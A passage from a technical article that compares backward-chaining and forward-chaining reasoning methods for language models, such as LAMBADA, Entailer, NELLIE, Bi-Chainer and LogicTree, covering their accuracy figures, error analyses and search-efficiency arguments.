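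When the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM replaced the largest one, goal decomposition and sign agreement did about as well as before, but fact check and rule selection became much less accurate. Kazemi and colleagues point out that these two modules have to compare the goal with a whole list of facts or rules, whereas the others handle only one rule and one goal. With the 8-billion-parameter version, every module got much worse, and some were close to random guessing.

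The LAMBADA paper concludes that the right step size depends on the model. A small model might need rule selection split further, perhaps into one call for each rule, while a stronger model might manage with fewer, larger steps. By this reasoning, LAMBADA's four modules suited PaLM in 2022, and a later model could need a different division or none.

The modules' accuracy hardly changed when the test questions used different words or phrasing from the examples in their prompts. In one test, Kazemi and colleagues replaced the names, animals, adjectives and verbs in the questions with words that appeared nowhere in ProofWriter, so that a dog might become a bison. In another, they reworded the rules, turning "[X] things are [Y]" into "It is a truth that [X] things are always [Y] as well".

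Small backward steps may still be harder for language models than small forward ones. *LogicTree* (2025), which compares LAMBADA with forward methods, reports that forward reasoning is more accurate per step.

### Entailer: premises from the model itself

LAMBADA can only use rules that someone has supplied. A question such as whether a suit of armor conducts electricity comes with none, although most people could explain the answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, used a language model to supply the missing *premises*, statements that together would establish the goal. The model was T5, with 11 billion parameters, which they trained to do three things:

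- Given a goal, write premises that would entail it. For "A paperclip is made of metal", the premises might be that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal.
- Given a single statement, score how likely it is to be true, from 0 to 1. This is the *direct score*.
- Given premises and a goal, score whether the goal follows from them, regardless of whether the premises are true.

Tafjord and colleagues say that the model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. This definition applies whether or not language models have beliefs as people do.

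To build one step of a proof, the program has the model write several sets of premises, up to six in the tests. It discards any set in which a premise or the inference scores below 0.5, and keeps the set with the highest *proof score*, which is the product of all those scores:

proof score = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s(pₙ) × e

Here s(pᵢ) is the score of premise i, and e is the score of the inference. Each premise then becomes a sub-goal, and the program looks for premises that would establish it. A statement's final score is the higher of its direct score and its proof score. If the proof score isn't higher, the program discards the proof and the statement becomes a *leaf*, an end point of the proof.

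In an example from the paper, with invented numbers, the statement "A suit of armor conducts electricity" has a direct score of only 0.6. The model generates the premises that a suit of armor is made of metal, which scores 0.98, and that metals conduct electricity, which scores 0.99. The inference from these premises to the original statement scores 0.97. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.94. This is higher than 0.6, so the program keeps the proof. It would then try to prove that a suit of armor is made of metal, but would keep a new proof only if it scored above 0.98. If none did, that premise would stay a leaf.

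Unlike LAMBADA, which stops searching when it reaches a fact from the theory, Entailer stops at a statement that already scores so high that further premises would not raise its score.

For a multiple-choice question, the program turns each option into a goal, builds the best proof it can for each, and picks the option with the highest-scoring proof. It requires at least one step of proof, even when the model is already confident.

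The two scoring tasks needed examples of bad proofs, which EntailmentBank doesn't contain. Tafjord and colleagues got them by having an early version of Entailer generate proofs of wrong answers. One such proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers judged the premises and the inferences separately in 3,673 of these proofs. In the rabbit proof, the inference is valid but the second premise is false.

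### How good were Entailer's answers and proofs?

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer without further training on 500 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA and 557 questions from QuaRTz about how one quantity affects another. With proofs up to three steps deep, it scored 75.2% on OpenBookQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz. The same model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it chose answers by their direct scores. The proofs did not significantly change accuracy, but they gave the user an argument to inspect. Each question took about six minutes, or 80 seconds with single-step proofs.

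Six annotators compared Entailer's explanations with those of Macaw, an earlier question-answering system, without knowing which system had produced each one. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's explanations and 34% of Macaw's. They rated about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and were unsure about nearly all the rest, rather than judging them false. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

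These ratings cover only single-step proofs, for 100 questions that Entailer had answered correctly. Longer proofs have more steps that could be wrong, and a proof of a wrong answer must contain a mistake unless the question is faulty.

Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong even though the direct score picked the right answer. A false premise caused 33% of these errors. For example, Entailer generated the conclusion that plants in a desert grow closer together from the premises that a desert contains little water and that plants crowd together to conserve water when there is less of it. The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false. Another 20% involved faulty questions, such as those with more than one good answer.

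The other 47% had faulty reasoning. In the largest group, 20% of the total, a premise nearly repeated the goal, so the "proof" added very little. In some others, the inference ran in the wrong direction. One example was that cooking food requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can supply heat.

### Sound inferences from false beliefs

The desert example shows that Entailer cannot guarantee a true conclusion, even when every step is valid and every score is high. Its program checks that the model accepts each premise and each inference, so a false statement passes whenever the model accepts it.

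Tafjord and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation. A user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, and Entailer answers that it can, because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper is not magnetic. Entailer reaches the opposite answer when this correction is added to its input. The proof made the error easy to find, but only for a user who knew something about copper.

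Judging whether a statement is true and judging whether an inference is valid are separate abilities, and *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) measures each one. Its 3,000 inferences, some valid and some invalid, use both true and false statements. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly judged the truth of 87.1% of the statements and the validity of 79.2% of the inferences. If its errors were independent, it would judge both premises and the inference correctly in about 60% of two-premise steps (0.871 × 0.871 × 0.792). Newer models should do better, but even with a low error rate, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of leaves in a proof.

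One possible repair is to look for contradictions among the model's beliefs, since at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes REFLEX, a system that collects the beliefs relevant to a question and uses a solver to change some of them to remove conflicts. The beliefs became 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent, but accuracy on the questions stayed the same. A consistent set of beliefs can still include a false one, such as the belief that copper is magnetic, if nothing else in the set contradicts it.

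### NELLIE: leaves from a trusted collection

The system in *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) can end a branch only at a statement from outside the model, taken from a collection that people have written or checked. In the main tests, this collection was WorldTree, a set of about 9,000 science facts that the EntailmentBank annotators also used to build their trees. Details given in the question also count as facts.

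NELLIE runs on a Prolog engine, which tries three ways of proving a goal:

1. Find a fact in the collection that entails the goal.
2. Have a language model write two premises that would entail the goal, and prove both of them.
3. Retrieve one premise from the collection, have the model write the other, and prove only that one.

NELLIE matches a goal to a stored fact if a trained classifier labels the fact as entailing the goal, and it uses the classifier's confidence as the score. Ordinary unification would fail here because a generated sentence rarely has exactly the same words as a stored one. A proof's score is the lowest of its steps' scores, not their product as in Entailer.

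The requirement makes the search much harder, because there may be many good arguments for a goal but few whose leaves all appear among 9,000 sentences. Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen sets of premises for a question, while NELLIE has to consider hundreds or thousands. To make matches more likely, Weir and colleagues have the model write premises in forms common in WorldTree, such as "… is a kind of …". The third way of proving a goal also helps, because half of the step is already in the collection.

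Weir and colleagues compared NELLIE, which uses a 3-billion-parameter model to write premises, with two sizes of Entailer. They trained the smaller Entailer themselves on Tafjord and colleagues' data.

| System | EntailmentBank questions | WorldTree questions |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE, 3 billion parameters | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Entailer, 3 billion, one step | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer, 3 billion, up to three steps | 48.7% | 45.2% |
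| Entailer, 11 billion, one step | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| Entailer, 11 billion, up to three steps | 73.2% | 73.2% |

NELLIE clearly beat Entailer at the same size and came within three points of the larger Entailer. Allowing the small Entailer model deeper proofs made it 16 points worse on EntailmentBank. A likely reason is that the scores it assigned for truth and validity were too unreliable to support a longer search, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

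Like the old rule-based systems, NELLIE also improves when someone adds facts to its collection. WorldTree contains only some of the facts that OpenBookQA questions require. When Weir and colleagues added everyday facts, such as that a suit of armor is made of metal, NELLIE's accuracy on these questions rose by 11 to 12 percentage points.

### True leaves, false conclusions

A proof whose leaves are all trusted can still contain invalid steps. Weir and colleagues read 50 of NELLIE's proofs of correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had a step that left something out.

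NELLIE also found "proofs" of false statements from true facts. These often applied what holds for a class to every member, as if penguins could fly because birds can. In one, NELLIE derived that sound can travel only through solids, because sound travels only through matter and solids are made of matter. Other proofs used the same word in two senses. NELLIE's proof that cutting wood with a saw requires light relied on the statement "saw requires light", which it derived from the fact that seeing requires light.

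In a later study, *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) examined how often language models propose good steps. Four of the researchers rated about 1,000 sets of premises that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written during backward searches. They scored whether each premise was relevant, whether it repeated another and, for the science questions, whether it was true. They then rated whether the premises together were sufficient for the goal.

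Only 27% of the sets passed. Almost half contained an irrelevant premise, and 28% of those rated for truth contained a false one. One set was meant to prove that erosion best explains the Grand Canyon's width. Its premises were that erosion can change a landscape, the canyon is a landscape, and becoming wider is a change. All three are true, but they don't connect erosion with the widening. The pass rate is low partly because the sample included goals that were wrong answers, and the ratings apply to proposals before any filtering. Still, the ratings show how much a backward search depends on the check that removes bad steps.

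Weir, Sanders and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 apply their rating instructions to thousands more steps, and trained smaller models on the results. They used these models as checkers in TREEWISE, a successor to NELLIE that can also take the leaves of its proofs from Wikipedia. The new checkers raised TREEWISE's accuracy on EntailmentBank questions from 72.8% to 79.2% with WorldTree, and from 69.0% to 73.2% with Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.3%.

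The proofs also scored higher for quality. GPT-4 gave those scores using the same instructions it had used to label the checkers' training data, so human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

### Systems from late 2024 to 2026

Wikipedia often lacks the obvious general statements that a proof needs. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) filled the gaps with about 20,000 statements that GPT-4 had written while explaining the answers to other science questions. With these, TREEWISE could trace 92% of correct answers back to its sources, up from 84%, and its accuracy rose from 69% to 78%.

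About three-quarters of the knowledge in those proofs came from GPT-4's statements, so most of the leaves were again a model's beliefs. Unlike with Entailer, a person can read and correct all of these statements in advance. Until someone does, the fact that a proof is "grounded" is little evidence that it is true.

A checker can also rely on its own beliefs without anyone noticing. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a goal and some evidence, and asked whether the evidence was enough to establish the goal. When they removed part of the necessary evidence from EntailmentBank items, GPT-4o recognized the gap only 34.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, apparently because it filled in the missing facts from its own knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the gap 67.9% of the time, and an older, smaller classifier trained specifically to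 judge entailment did so 83.5% of the time.

Stricter checkers also rejected complete evidence more often. The same classifier accepted only 76.8% of it, compared with 97.4% for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Cheng and colleagues also found the backward step useful outside proofs. Having a model propose the premises a goal would need, then searching for them, consistently improved evidence retrieval.

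Some newer systems combine premises proposed by a language model with formal logic. *VeriCoT* (2025) starts from a finished chain-of-thought and translates each step into a logical formula. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, a language model looks for premises that would support it, either in the source documents or in common sense, such as "a father is a parent". VeriCoT rejects any premise that contradicts what it has already established. Like REFLEX, it doesn't catch a false premise that contradicts nothing.

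Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, also use a language model to supply missing rules, but a solver does the deduction. Their system, ARGOS, works forwards by prompting the model to suggest what follows from statements the solver has derived. They decided against working backwards from the goal because they found language models much easier to prompt in the forward direction. ARGOS counts a rule as common sense if a language model rates it as plausible without any context, which is close to Entailer's definition of belief.

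Backward decomposition is also used to judge the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) has a language model split a claim about an agent's work into claims that are easier to check. One might be that the agent fixed the reported bug, and another that it introduced no new defects. The model can then restate the first more specifically, for example as a claim that a loop now processes every item exactly once.

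Entailer's premises only have to be sufficient for the goal, so if one is false, that proof fails but another may still succeed. The claims in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* are meant to be necessary as well, so a single false one refutes the original claim. The list of claims must also be complete. If the model omitted the question of new defects, every claim on its list could be true of a repair that broke something else.

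## Which direction needs less searching?

Kazemi and colleagues chose backward chaining for LAMBADA because they think it finds proofs more efficiently than forward chaining. They argue that forward chaining has to search through combinations of facts and rules, which backward chaining avoids. They add that, long before language models, research on automated reasoning had shown backward search to be significantly more efficient. The argument about combinations holds for a language model that must pick several statements at once. But the earlier finding about efficiency doesn't hold for simple if-then theories, because an ordinary program can chain forwards through them with very little computation.

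### Choosing three statements out of twelve

To illustrate the problem, Kazemi and colleagues use a theory about Anne, with the goal "Anne is white". It has seven facts. Anne is cold, nice and pink (a single fact), kind, green, big and young (also a single fact), rough, and round. Five rules lead to the goal:

- Rule 1: cold and red people are white.
- Rule 2: nice and blue people are white.
- Rule 3: kind and green people are white.
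- Rule 4: cold and round people are white.
- Rule 5: big and green people are white.

To derive the goal in one step, a forward reasoner needs a rule and two facts that match it. There are 21 ways to pick two facts out of seven, so with five rules there are 5 × 21 = 105 combinations. Three of these derive the goal. Kazemi and colleagues name one, which uses rule 4. The other two use rules 3 and 5, and they work because Anne is also kind, green and big.

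A backward reasoner first compares the goal with the five consequents, all of which match. It tries rule 1 and fails because no fact or rule makes Anne red, then tries rule 2 and fails because nothing makes her blue. When rule 3 succeeds, it has checked six sub-goals, and trying all five rules would have required only ten. It looks up each sub-goal separately, so it doesn't need to consider pairs of facts.

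With so few statements, the saving is modest. Comparing the goal with each of the five rules, then each of the ten sub-goals with the seven facts, takes at most 75 comparisons, against 105 combinations. With ten times as many facts and rules, the gap widens to at most 7,050 comparisons against 120,750 combinations.

Selection-inference avoids the joint choice by scoring statements and picking them one at a time, so three picks from the twelve take at most 36 scores. But it can't undo a bad first pick. If it starts with rule 1, no two facts will complete the step, so the round produces either nothing useful or an unsupported conclusion.

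Backward and forward systems can both recover from a bad choice. LAMBADA, which works backward, can try another rule when a sub-goal fails. Creswell and Shanahan's forward system uses beam search to keep several lines of reasoning open.

### Forward chaining in linear time

An ordinary forward-chaining program can take each rule in turn and look up its conditions separately, as a backward reasoner does, so it doesn't list the 105 combinations either. For Anne's theory, it looks up ten conditions among seven facts.

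A better method avoids even these repeated lookups. For each rule, the program keeps a count of the conditions not yet known to be true. When a statement becomes known, the program lowers the count for every rule that has it as a condition. When a count reaches zero, the program adds that rule's consequent to the known facts. It processes each condition at most once, so the total work grows only in proportion to the length of the theory. Dowling and Gallier published such linear-time algorithms for rules without variables in 1984.

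Most rules in these puzzles contain a variable, but it ranges over only a few people. "Kind and young people are nice" stands for one variable-free rule per person, so four such rules and two people give eight variable-free rules. The number grows much faster when a rule relates several people to each other. With three variables and 100 people, a single rule stands for a million variable-free ones.

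Backward chaining can do far worse on the same kind of theory. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Reasoning with Horn Clauses*, give an example that amounts to a ladder with two statements on each rung. Either statement on a rung implies both statements on the rung above. There are no facts, so nothing can be proved. A backward program that starts 20 rungs up has two possible sub-goals, each of which again has two, and so on to the bottom. Without a memory, it takes about a million (2²⁰) steps to determine that the goal has no proof, although the theory has only 80 rules and 42 different statements. A forward program stops at once because it has no facts to start from.

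If the backward program records which sub-goals have failed, it needs to examine each statement only once. LAMBADA keeps such a record, so it would handle the ladder easily.

A loop check also fails on some theories. In another of Brachman and Levesque's examples, x is less than y if x + 1 is less than y. Starting from the goal "0 is less than 0", this rule produces the sub-goals "1 is less than 0", "2 is less than 0", and so on. No sub-goal recurs, so only a depth limit stops the search.

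*The Search Efficiency of Theorem Proving Strategies* (Plaisted, 1994) compares 23 search strategies on rules without variables. Most of the forward strategies need only linear work in the worst case, but none use the goal to decide what to derive. The backward strategies do use the goal, but most can take exponentially long unless they store sub-goals. Plaisted proved these worst cases with specially constructed theories, so they don't predict how long a typical puzzle takes.

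One of the forward strategies has a problem much like the one Kazemi and colleagues describe, because it considers combinations that it could handle one piece at a time. It can satisfy a rule's conditions in any order and stores every partly satisfied version of the rule. A rule with ten conditions then has up to 1,024 versions, one for each subset of conditions still to be met. If the program always takes the conditions in the same order, there are only about ten.

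Despite these results, Plaisted thought that hard theorems would require working backwards, because a program that only combines general axioms is unlikely to reach the right theorem. Plaisted called it a dilemma that most strategies either ignored the goal or were inefficient.

The dilemma is worse for language models. A solver can derive thousands of irrelevant conclusions quickly because each step takes only a few machine instructions, whereas each step with a language model may require a call to the model. Tafjord and colleagues' ProofWriter system from 2020 could use a model to derive everything that follows from a theory, one conclusion at a time, and then check whether the goal was among the results. Creswell and colleagues objected that this takes too much computation, which is why their selection module takes the question into account.

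### Searching from both ends

A third possibility is to work forwards from the facts and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Suppose every step offers three options and the proof is six steps long. A search in one direction has up to 3⁶ = 729 end points, while two searches of three steps each have up to 3³ = 27 apiece, or 54 in total.

The saving depends on recognizing when the searches have met. A program that stores exact statements can look each one up, but a language model may have to decide whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. The calculation also treats each line of reasoning separately. If many lines lead to the same few statements, as on the ladder, a program that records where it has been has fewer than 729 statements to visit.

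It also assumes three options in both directions, which is rarely true. If each fact leads to two conclusions but each goal has five possible rules, six forward steps have 64 end points and six backward steps have 15,625. With the numbers reversed, backward search has the advantage. Which direction needs less searching therefore depends on the theory and the question:

- **Many facts and one goal.** Suppose the theory about Anna and Ben included a thousand more tall people. Forward chaining that ignores the goal would derive that each of them is loud and not green, which makes 2,000 useless facts. Backward chaining from "Anna is green" would still need only one sub-goal and two facts.
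- **Few facts and many rules for the goal.** Suppose the only fact is that Anna is kind, and a hundred rules give a hundred different reasons for being green, one of which is being kind. Forward chaining applies one rule and is finished. Backward chaining might try the other 99 first.
- **Many goals and one theory.** A forward program can derive everything once and then look up each answer. If the theory is very large and each goal concerns only a small part of it, backward chaining may still be cheaper, as Plaisted points out.
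- **No definite goal.** Someone who wants to know what follows from new data has no statement to work back from, so forward chaining is the natural choice.

A question such as "What color is Fiona?" falls between these cases. Kazemi and colleagues say LAMBADA can't answer it, because the program needs a complete statement to prove or disprove. It could test "Fiona is red", "Fiona is blue" and so on, but each color would need a separate search. Selection-inference can work with the question as written. Backward chaining doesn't inherently have LAMBADA's limitation, because a Prolog user can pose the goal "Fiona is X" and let unification find the value of X.

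Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County describe a simple way to mix the directions by having each rule specify how the program should use it. More recent systems built on language models choose the direction during the search.

### Bi-Chainer: changing direction when the path divides

*Bi-Chainer* (Liu, He and Song, 2024) reasons in one direction until a step produces several different results. It treats this as "confusion" and switches to the other direction, where the results may show which option to follow.

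In one example, the goal is "The tiger is green". The system starts by working forwards. From the fact that the tiger is blue, it derives that the tiger eats the squirrel, and from another fact, it derives that the mouse likes the squirrel. It now has two conclusions to choose between, so it switches to working backwards from the goal. Two rules would make the tiger green. One requires the tiger to be big, which nothing establishes. The other requires it to be blue and to eat the squirrel. The first condition is a given fact and the second was derived in the forward steps, so the proof is complete.

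Liu and colleagues say that LAMBADA fails on this example because it tries shorter rules first and so starts with the one about being big. That order would waste some calls, but it shouldn't by itself produce a wrong verdict, because LAMBADA as Kazemi and colleagues describe it tries the longer rule when the shorter one fails. Either another module made a mistake or the version that Liu and colleagues tested didn't go back to try the longer rule.

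Liu and colleagues ran all the systems on GPT-4 and counted the calls per question. The test sets included FOLIO, which has logic problems written by experts, and AR-LSAT, which has questions from American law school admission tests. The table gives the averages, some of them calculated from the ratios in their paper.

| Test set | Selection-inference | LAMBADA | Bi-Chainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 19.4 | 16.0 | 14.3 |
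| FOLIO | 17.4 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| ParaRules | 18.2 | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| AR-LSAT | 29.5 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Bi-Chainer made the fewest calls on every set, though only 11% to 15% fewer than LAMBADA on the first three. LAMBADA, which chains backward, made fewer calls than forward chaining on those three sets but more on AR-LSAT, where each question has five options to evaluate.

The gap on ProofWriter is also much smaller than in LAMBADA's original tests, where selection-inference made 11.8 times as many calls at depth five. The two studies used different models and mixes of depths, so the number of calls evidently depends on much more than the direction of search.

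Bi-Chainer gave the right verdict on 72.0% of 200 ParaRules questions, compared with 67.5% for LAMBADA, 65.5% for selection-inference and 61.5% for chain-of-thought. Its lead over LAMBADA is nine questions, which could be due to chance. Its lead over chain-of-thought was much clearer on FOLIO, where Bi-Chainer scored 81.2% and chain-of-thought 59.6%.

Liu and colleagues also read 50 proofs from each system, all for depth-five ProofWriter questions that the system had judged correctly. They accepted 98% of Bi-Chainer's proofs, 94% of LAMBADA's, 78% of selection-inference's and 68% of chain-of-thought's. Bi-Chainer's lead over LAMBADA is only two proofs. Choosing rules remained the hardest task for Bi-Chainer. In a small test of each module, the one that chooses rules was 91.5% accurate, while every other module scored above 95%.

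### LogicTree: a forward search that looks back for missing facts

LogicTree addresses the combinatorial choice by starting from one fact and asking the language model which rules that fact satisfies, fully or in part. If a rule has another condition, a second module identifies the missing fact and looks for it among the facts given or derived so far.

For Anne, the program might start with "Anne is cold". Two of the five rules mention being cold. Rule 1 also requires Anne to be red, but that fact isn't available, so the branch ends. Rule 4 also requires her to be round, which is a known fact, so the model derives that she is white. The program has looked through the rules once and searched for two more facts, without choosing a rule and a pair of facts together.

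The program puts everything it derives into a shared store, so a conclusion from one branch can supply a missing condition in another. Without the store, the proof accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 97.0% to 90.0% on ProofWriter and from 96.3% to 87.5% on ParaRules.

The language model is given the goal only when it checks whether a new conclusion settles it, which keeps it from inventing premises to suit the goal. The program uses the goal to decide what to try first, through simple word matching. It starts with facts that have the same subject as the goal and share words with many rules. Among the selected rules, it ranks those that share words with the goal higher.

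This ordering greatly reduced the average number of steps on ProofWriter, from 47.0 with a random order to 30.6 when a language model did the ranking and 23.5 with word matching. Proof accuracy also rose, from 91.7% with a random order to 97.0% with word matching. A forward search can therefore get much of the benefit of having a goal without chaining backwards from it.

*LogicTree* compares several systems on five sets of logic puzzles. One of them is tree-of-thought, a forward search in which a language model proposes and explores several possible next steps. These are the averages with GPT-4o:

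| System | Proof accuracy | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 72.0% | 4.4 |
| Selection-inference | 70.4% | 17.0 |
| Tree-of-thought | 83.1% | 15.7 |
| LAMBADA | 81.6% | 21.5 |
| LogicTree | 95.6% | 20.3 |

A step is one call to a module, except in chain-of-thought, where it is one written inference within a single output. Proof accuracy here is the share of all questions with a correct proof, ignoring mistakes on branches that the final proof doesn't use. Selection-inference could make at most 20 calls per question, while the tree searches could make up to 80, so its low step count is partly due to the limit.

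LAMBADA needed more steps than tree-of-thought on average, but not on every test set. On ParaRules, it took 21.2 steps, compared with 6.4 for tree-of-thought. On LogicNLI, it took 22.9, compared with 32.9. A goal should help most on theories like LogicNLI's, which are large and offer many paths, only one of which leads to the proof.

The paper gives three reasons why backward chaining takes more steps. The first is that a forward search can reuse every fact it derives, even on a failed branch, while a failed backward branch produces nothing reusable. This overstates the difference, because a backward branch can prove one condition of a rule before failing on another. The proved condition remains true, and LAMBADA as originally described stores it for later use.

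The second reason is that a backward search has to consider rules that would disprove the goal as well as rules that would prove it. This adds to the searching when the verdict may be "unknown".

The third reason concerns rules with several conditions. Suppose a goal requires Dave to be both blue and cold, and there are five rules for each. *LogicTree* counts 5 × 5 = 25 paths for a backward search, compared with 5 + 5 = 10 for a forward search that starts from the facts that Dave is blue and cold. A standard Prolog program can multiply its work this way because, when the second sub-goal fails, it goes back and looks for other proofs of the first. LAMBADA instead looks for only one proof of each sub-goal and drops the rule if either search fails, so it tries at most ten rules at this level.

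### Reason from Future: one step back, one step forward

*Reason from Future* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) alternates the two directions at every step. The language model first proposes what the last step before the target might be, and this becomes the new target. The model then takes one forward step towards the new target. The program repeats both steps until the forward and backward sides meet.

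One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 6 and 11. If attempts to finish with 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 have failed, the model might propose 2 × 12. Making 2 and 12 is easier than making 24 directly, since 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and 1 + 11 = 12. If a proposed last step fails, the program returns to an earlier state and prompts the model to avoid that attempt.

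Xu and colleagues compared this method with cumulative reasoning, which works forward by building intermediate results. They counted how many states each search visited on 100 puzzles of medium difficulty.

| Model | Method | Solved | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Tree-of-thought | 74% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4 | Cumulative reasoning | 94% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | Reason from Future | 95% | 9.3 |
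| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Cumulative reasoning | 19% | 89.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Reason from Future | 89% | 9.9 |

With GPT-4, the gain over cumulative reasoning was small, but the much weaker Llama model went from solving about a fifth of the puzzles to nearly all of them. The table counts states rather than model calls, however. Reason from Future requires a backward step, a forward step and a check each time, so it saves less computation than the difference in states would imply.

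Xu and colleagues also added an extra 1 to each puzzle. Every puzzle stays solvable, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing, but the search has more combinations to try. GPT-4's score fell from 94% to 76% when it used cumulative reasoning and from 95% to 89% when it used Reason from Future.

Arithmetic suits a backward step well because a model can easily guess a few likely ways to finish at 24. There are infinitely many others, such as 25 − 1 and 48 ÷ 2, so the method depends on good guesses and doesn't search systematically.

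Reason from Future also helped with word problems, where the program keeps every intermediate result instead of abandoning failed paths. In one problem, Jon beats James by 10 minutes in a triathlon, and the model must find how long James took to run. With chain-of-thought, the model subtracted the 10 minutes from Jon's total time and got 39 minutes. With Reason from Future, it first worked out that it needed James's total time, then added the 10 minutes to Jon's total and reached the correct answer of 59 minutes.

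On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Llama model scored 75.6% with chain-of-thought and 83.8% with Reason from Future. When Xu and colleagues had it write the whole backward chain before taking any forward steps, the score fell to 69.8%. They suggest that a long backward plan goes wrong without new information from forward steps.

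## What happened when the two directions were tested against each other?

In the best-known comparison, from the LAMBADA paper, Kazemi and colleagues ran LAMBADA, selection-inference and chain-of-thought on the same 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. LAMBADA gave many more correct verdicts, especially on deep questions. But it differs from selection-inference in more than direction, so its higher accuracy alone doesn't show that backward chaining is better. Experiments that compare it with stronger forward methods find a smaller advantage or none.

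### LAMBADA against two forward methods

Kazemi and colleagues used the first 1,000 test questions from the open-world version of ProofWriter, including those whose verdict is "unknown". They also used the invented-word version of PrOntoQA, which has only two verdicts, and the 500 ParaRules questions they corrected by hand. All three methods learned the task from a few solved examples in the prompt. The figures come from a workshop version of the LAMBADA paper.

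| Test set | Depth | Chain-of-thought | Selection-inference | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 0 | 77% | 97% | 98% |
| ProofWriter | 1 | 59% | 61% | 90% |
| ProofWriter | 2 | 58% | 56% | 87% |
| ProofWriter | 3 | 54% | 51% | 82% |
| ProofWriter | 5 | 50% | 46% | 72% |
| PrOntoQA | 1 | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| PrOntoQA | 3 | 76% | 52% | 99% |
| PrOntoQA | 5 | 70% | 45% | 96% |
| ParaRules | up to 5 | 60% | not tested | 86% |

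Kazemi and colleagues report relative gains. At depth five on ProofWriter, LAMBADA scored 44% higher than chain-of-thought (22 percentage points) and 56% higher than selection-inference (26 points). On PrOntoQA, the relative gains were 37% over chain-of-thought and 113% over selection-inference.

The 113% gain is so large because selection-inference scored only 45% on a test with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing. On PrOntoQA, both chaining systems answered "false" when they found no proof. Selection-inference often found none, and most of the depth-five goals were true, so it was often wrong. LAMBADA's 96% also includes false goals that it neither proved nor disproved, because the same rule counted them as correct.

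Chain-of-thought had particular trouble with "unknown" questions, where the facts and rules could not settle the goal. A proof gives the model a series of steps to imitate, but there is no natural series of steps for showing that no proof exists, so the examples in the prompt only stated that the goal could not be settled. When Kazemi and colleagues removed the unknown questions from ProofWriter, chain-of-thought became competitive, and its accuracy fell only slightly as depth increased.

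### Why selection-inference needed 219 calls

At depth five on ProofWriter, selection-inference called the model an average of 219.3 times per question and LAMBADA called it 18.5 times, a ratio of 11.8. At depth one, the averages were 27.3 and 7.3.

Most of this difference probably comes from how selection-inference chose its statements. At depth five, it ran for five rounds and made about 44 calls in each, but it needed only one call per round to draw the conclusion. That number makes sense if the program scored each candidate statement in a separate call.

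The gap in the number of calls disappears when the selection module writes its choice in a single call. *LogicTree* counts two calls per round, one for selection and one for inference. On ProofWriter with GPT-4o, selection-inference averaged 19.4 calls and LAMBADA 19.6. Between the two studies, the count for selection-inference fell by a factor of 11, while LAMBADA's hardly changed.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of time. A computer can score many statements at once because no score depends on another, but LAMBADA must make its calls one after another because each answer determines the next call. Kazemi and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that LAMBADA needs far more calls than chain-of-thought, which needs one.

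### Why the forward method failed

To find out where selection-inference went wrong, Kazemi and colleagues looked at depth-five PrOntoQA questions with true goals that the method had failed to prove, and checked how often each of its five inferences belonged to the reference proof. The first did 53% of the time, the second 47%, the third 34%, and the fourth and fifth 31%.

They had expected later inferences to be easier, because fewer steps should remain. They attribute the decline to the theory growing with each new inference, which leaves more combinations to search. But the theory grows by at most one statement per round, so it has gained at most four by the fifth round. Another possible cause is the drift that Saparov and He found in chain-of-thought, where a model that had left the correct proof became less and less likely to return to it. The measurement can't separate these causes,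 and it covers only failed proofs.

Selection-inference also repeated inferences. Kazemi and colleagues examined depth-five ProofWriter questions that had a proof but that selection-inference had answered "unknown". All five inferences were different in only 29% of these cases. In 10%, the system made just two different inferences, and in 7% it made the same one five times.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that forward chaining in general may have this problem of repeating conclusions. However, an ordinary forward-chaining program ignores conclusions it already has, and selection-inference could do the same with a simple check for duplicates. The LogicTree system includes such a check and abandons any branch that only rederives a known fact.

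Selection-inference can also improve without a change of direction. *MindMap* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2024) grouped the facts by subject and had the model select a whole group instead of separate facts. In the Anna and Ben theory, the model would receive "Anna is kind" and "Anna is young" together. Grouping the facts significantly improved selection-inference on ProofWriter and bAbI, particularly on questions that take several steps.

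### How chain-of-thought got the right verdicts

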